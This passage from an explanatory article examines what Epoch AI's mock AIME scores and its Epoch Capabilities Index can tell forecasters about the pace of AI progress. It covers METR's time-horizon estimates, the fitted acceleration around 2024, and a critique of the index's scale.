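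Harder questions in the old format have not stayed hard for AI models as long as one might have hoped. FrontierMath was meant to be much harder than the mock AIME, and GPT-5 scored 22% on the current version of its hardest tier, but the best score on that tier is now also 100%. In September 2026 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the argument.

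## What the scores can tell a forecaster

### Extrapolating from the scores alone

The mock AIME scores are useful for studying the pace of AI progress because Epoch AI tested old and new models in the same way and dates each one by its release. Anyone may reuse the data with credit.

The main drawback of using these scores to forecast is that accuracy can't exceed 100%. GPT-4o scored 6%, and o1, released 218 days later, scored 73%. A straight line through the two scores rises by about 0.31 points a day and passes 100% on 15 March 2025. GPT-5 scored 91% almost five months after that date.

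Forecasters often use an S-shaped curve for bounded scores because it levels off before the maximum. The usual choice is the logistic curve, on which the odds of a correct answer, p/(1 − p), grow by a constant factor in each period. In the summer of 2024, a forecaster who drew a logistic curve through the scores of GPT-4 Turbo (7%, April) and Llama 3.1 (10%, July) would have predicted a score of 50% in March 2026. But o1 passed 50% in December 2024, 15 months earlier.

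That forecast would also have depended heavily on luck. If Llama 3.1 had solved one fewer problem, the same calculation would have put the 50% mark in late 2030. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 7% as the second point, the curve would have been flat and never reached 50%.

### Converting scores into task lengths

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR, an organisation that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, used Epoch AI's results on individual mock AIME problems to estimate each model's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon of the best models doubled about every three months on the mock AIME, compared with about every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software.

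METR had no record of how long people spend on each problem, so it estimated the times by dividing up the exam's 180 minutes. It assumed that the longest problem takes five times as long as the shortest, with the others spaced evenly between them on a logarithmic scale. That gives about 5 minutes for the first problem and 24 for the last. METR then adjusted the times for the chance that a strong contestant fails, using assumed success rates that fall from 98% on problem 1 to 10% on problem 15. If it divided the times by those rates, as it did for another benchmark, the last problem counts as a four-hour task, which is longer than the whole exam.

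The three-month figure is therefore much less reliable than the scores behind it. METR warns that its trends are fairly sensitive to the assumed task lengths. The set also has no problems that could test a horizon well beyond four hours.

The study shows why scores for older models are useful. When METR repeated the estimate with AIME scores collected from the web, the horizon appeared to grow faster, probably because models from early 2024 were missing.

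### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI's own way around the limits of a single test is to combine many of them in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. It is steeper for a benchmark whose problems are all about equally hard than for one whose problems vary widely in difficulty.

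Nobody can observe these numbers directly, so a program estimates them all together. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between expected and actual scores. A mild penalty discourages extreme values. When models have taken the same two benchmarks, their scores show which is harder. Llama 3 scored 23% on MATH Level 5 and 4% on the mock AIME, which raises the mock AIME's estimated difficulty relative to that of MATH Level 5. These overlaps let the program compare two models that have no test in common.

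Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with three scores or fewer.

The equation doesn't determine where zero is on the scale or how large a unit is. Adding the same amount to every C and D, for example, would leave the expected scores unchanged. The paper therefore sets the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. The public index uses a more convenient scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

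The index has grown since the paper and now covers 264 models, according to Epoch AI. Of its 59 benchmarks, 13 are Epoch AI's own tests, including the mock AIME. Another 32 come from outside leaderboards, and 14 rely on scores that developers reported. When a model has several scores on the same benchmark, for instance at different effort settings, the index uses the highest.

### Where the mock AIME helps to place a model

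Data from two models is enough to estimate a rough curve for the mock AIME. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o, which scored 6% on the test, at 128.8 on the index, and o1, which scored 73%, at 142.7. Putting these numbers into the equation gives a difficulty of about 139 and a slope of about 0.27 per index point. The table compares this curve with other models' scores.

| Model | ECI | Accuracy expected from the curve | Actual accuracy |
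|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | 8% | 7% |
| o1-mini | 136.6 | 35% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 139.7 | 55% | 53% |
| Grok 4 | 146.9 | 89% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.9 | 89% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 95% | 91% |

The curve fits the scores fairly well, though it slightly overestimates those of strong models. The fit isn't independent evidence for the index, because the mock AIME scores helped determine the ECI values.

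On this curve, expected accuracy rises from 10% to 90% between about 131 and 147 index points, roughly from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o3. The mock AIME is most useful for placing models in that range. Above it, large differences in capability hardly change the mock AIME score. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 153 on the index, and GPT-6 Astra, which led the index in September 2026, scores 166. Their expected accuracies are 98% and 99.9%, a difference of about one problem.

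The curve's slope at accuracy p is a·p(1 − p), so it flattens from 0.25a at 50% to 0.0475a at 95%. A one-point gain in accuracy near 95% therefore corresponds to about five times as much capability as one near 50%. One problem out of 45 corresponds to about 0.3 index points in the middle of the range and 1.7 near the top, so a wrong entry in the answer key or one memorised solution distorts a strong model's estimated capability far more than an average model's.

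As accuracy rises from 50% to 95%, the largest possible standard error of a score falls from 7.5 points of accuracy to 3.2. Converted into index points, it rises from 1.1 to 2.5, because each point of accuracy corresponds to more index points near the top.

A score of 100% doesn't match any finite capability, so it shows only that a model is well above the test's difficulty. This barely distorts the index. Near the top of the scale, changing a model's capability barely changes its expected accuracy, so the mock AIME has little influence on the fitted estimate. The estimates for the leading models of 2026 depend mostly on harder benchmarks.

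### How fast the index has risen

The index has no maximum, so a straight line is a more reasonable forecast for it than for accuracy. Ho and colleagues tested this from the start of September 2024, a difficult point to forecast from because the first reasoning models were about to appear. A line through the leading models up to then would have slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year, a much smaller error than being 15 months off on when models would reach 50% on the mock AIME.

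Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, using data from 1 September 2026 and counting only models that set a record in their group. The record rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models, based on 13 models, and by 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, based on 10 models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

The last model on the reasoning line is Claude Fable 5, from June 2026. Extended to the middle of September, the line gives just under 166 points, and Epoch AI reported 166 for GPT-6 Astra on 16 September. The match is close, but this is only one forecast, made three months ahead, with a 90% interval of 162 to 171. For 1 January 2027 the line gives 170, with an interval of 166 to 176.

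In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI looked for the date at which progress sped up. It fitted two connected straight lines to 17 record-setting models over the period from December 2021 to December 2025, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, an acceleration that Epoch AI rounds to 90%. Refitting the lines to random resamples of the data gave wide 90% intervals, from 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the bend.

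The fitted lines date the acceleration to April 2024, which is strange if reasoning models caused it, because the first ones came out that September. The method may explain the mismatch, since two connected lines can't represent a sudden jump and the best fit bends before the jump happens.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight types of curve by fitting each one to the data up to a certain date, checking its predictions for the next six months, and repeating this with later dates. It does this for the ECI, METR's time horizons on software tasks, and a mathematics index that includes results on individual mock AIME problems. Across these three measures, the best forecasts came from fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, which allows for a jump between them. Reasoning models started higher and then improved about two to three times as fast.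 Several other accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate.

### From contest mathematics to general ability

In the same report, a single straight line best fit a fourth measure, which comes from a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML. Epoch AI points out that the three measures that showed an acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, which makes it easier to train models by rewarding correct work. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. WeirdML is weak evidence for this because it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

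This is a good reason not to assume that AI improved as much at everything else when its score rose from 6% to 73%. For example, the benchmarks METR studied hardly cover the main skills of managers and nurses.

Even among the skills that benchmarks cover, mathematics can be a poor guide to the rest. The index gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 the same 146.9 points, but they scored 78% and 84% on the mock AIME. That gap fits the Claude models' record of doing worse at mathematics than their general level suggests, though chance could explain six points in a single comparison. Epoch AI measures such differences with separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. The Claude models' gap in mathematics may be closing, as Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both had a mathematics index within one point of their general index.

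Models from different companies can be uneven in opposite directions. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 for mathematics, 166 overall and 164 for software engineering, while Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 overall and 167 for software engineering. Anyone who used mathematics scores to choose between them for programming would therefore have picked the weaker programmer.

Combining benchmarks usually gives a better prediction than using one. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with the logarithm of METR's time horizons and found an R² of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect linear fit. GPQA Diamond alone gave 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62.

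It isn't clear why scores in different subjects rise together. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two explanations. Companies may work on many subjects at once, for instance by buying training data for each, or there may be an underlying general ability, like the one that IQ tests are meant to measure in people. The answer matters for forecasting because, if companies improve each subject separately, a change in their priorities could mean that scores in contest mathematics no longer rise with scores in other subjects.

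### What a point on the index means

Epoch AI says that differences between models' ECI values are meaningful, but that a single value means nothing by itself. It describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Other things people care about, it notes, need not be linear in ECI points. When the index launched, for example, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

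Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, disputes that the scale is linear in any meaningful sense. The distances between models depend on the choice of a logistic curve. On that curve, the seven points between o3 (84%) and GPT-5 (91%) count as 2.3 times as much progress as a rise from 50% to 57%, whereas on a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% the two gains would be equal. The data don't favour either shape, since Ho and colleagues got almost identical fits with the logistic curve (R² of 0.864) and the straight line (0.868).

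Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, because another curve would leave the broad picture much the same. A more serious problem is that the benchmarks have changed along with the models. Many new ones appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and their slopes average about 1.5 times those of older benchmarks. The index may have shifted towards the skills at which reasoning models excel, which would make general progress seem to accelerate. Lewis suspects the same of the mathematics index. MATH Level 5 is its only main component from before 2024, and its slope is 30–40% lower than those of the newer components, which include the mock AIME.

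The index estimates slopes to correct for them, so steeper slopes alone don't prove that the acceleration is false. Lewis acknowledges this and calls the evidence far from conclusive. A change of benchmarks can't explain the acceleration in contest mathematics, because GPT-4o and o1 faced the same 45 problems. But this doesn't show whether general capability accelerated, because the mock AIME is one of the reasoning tests that may have skewed the index.

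Ho and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the choice of benchmarks by dropping a random selection 100 times. The estimated pace stayed close to the original, with a median of 0.54 units a year on the paper's scale against 0.55 for the full set, so no small group of benchmarks drives the overall pace. This doesn't answer Lewis's point, because the remaining benchmarks would usually still include older, general tests for the early models and newer reasoning tests for the later ones. Refitting the index with only older or only newer benchmarks would be a more direct test, but Lewis decided against it because, with so little data, even a real acceleration might not show up.
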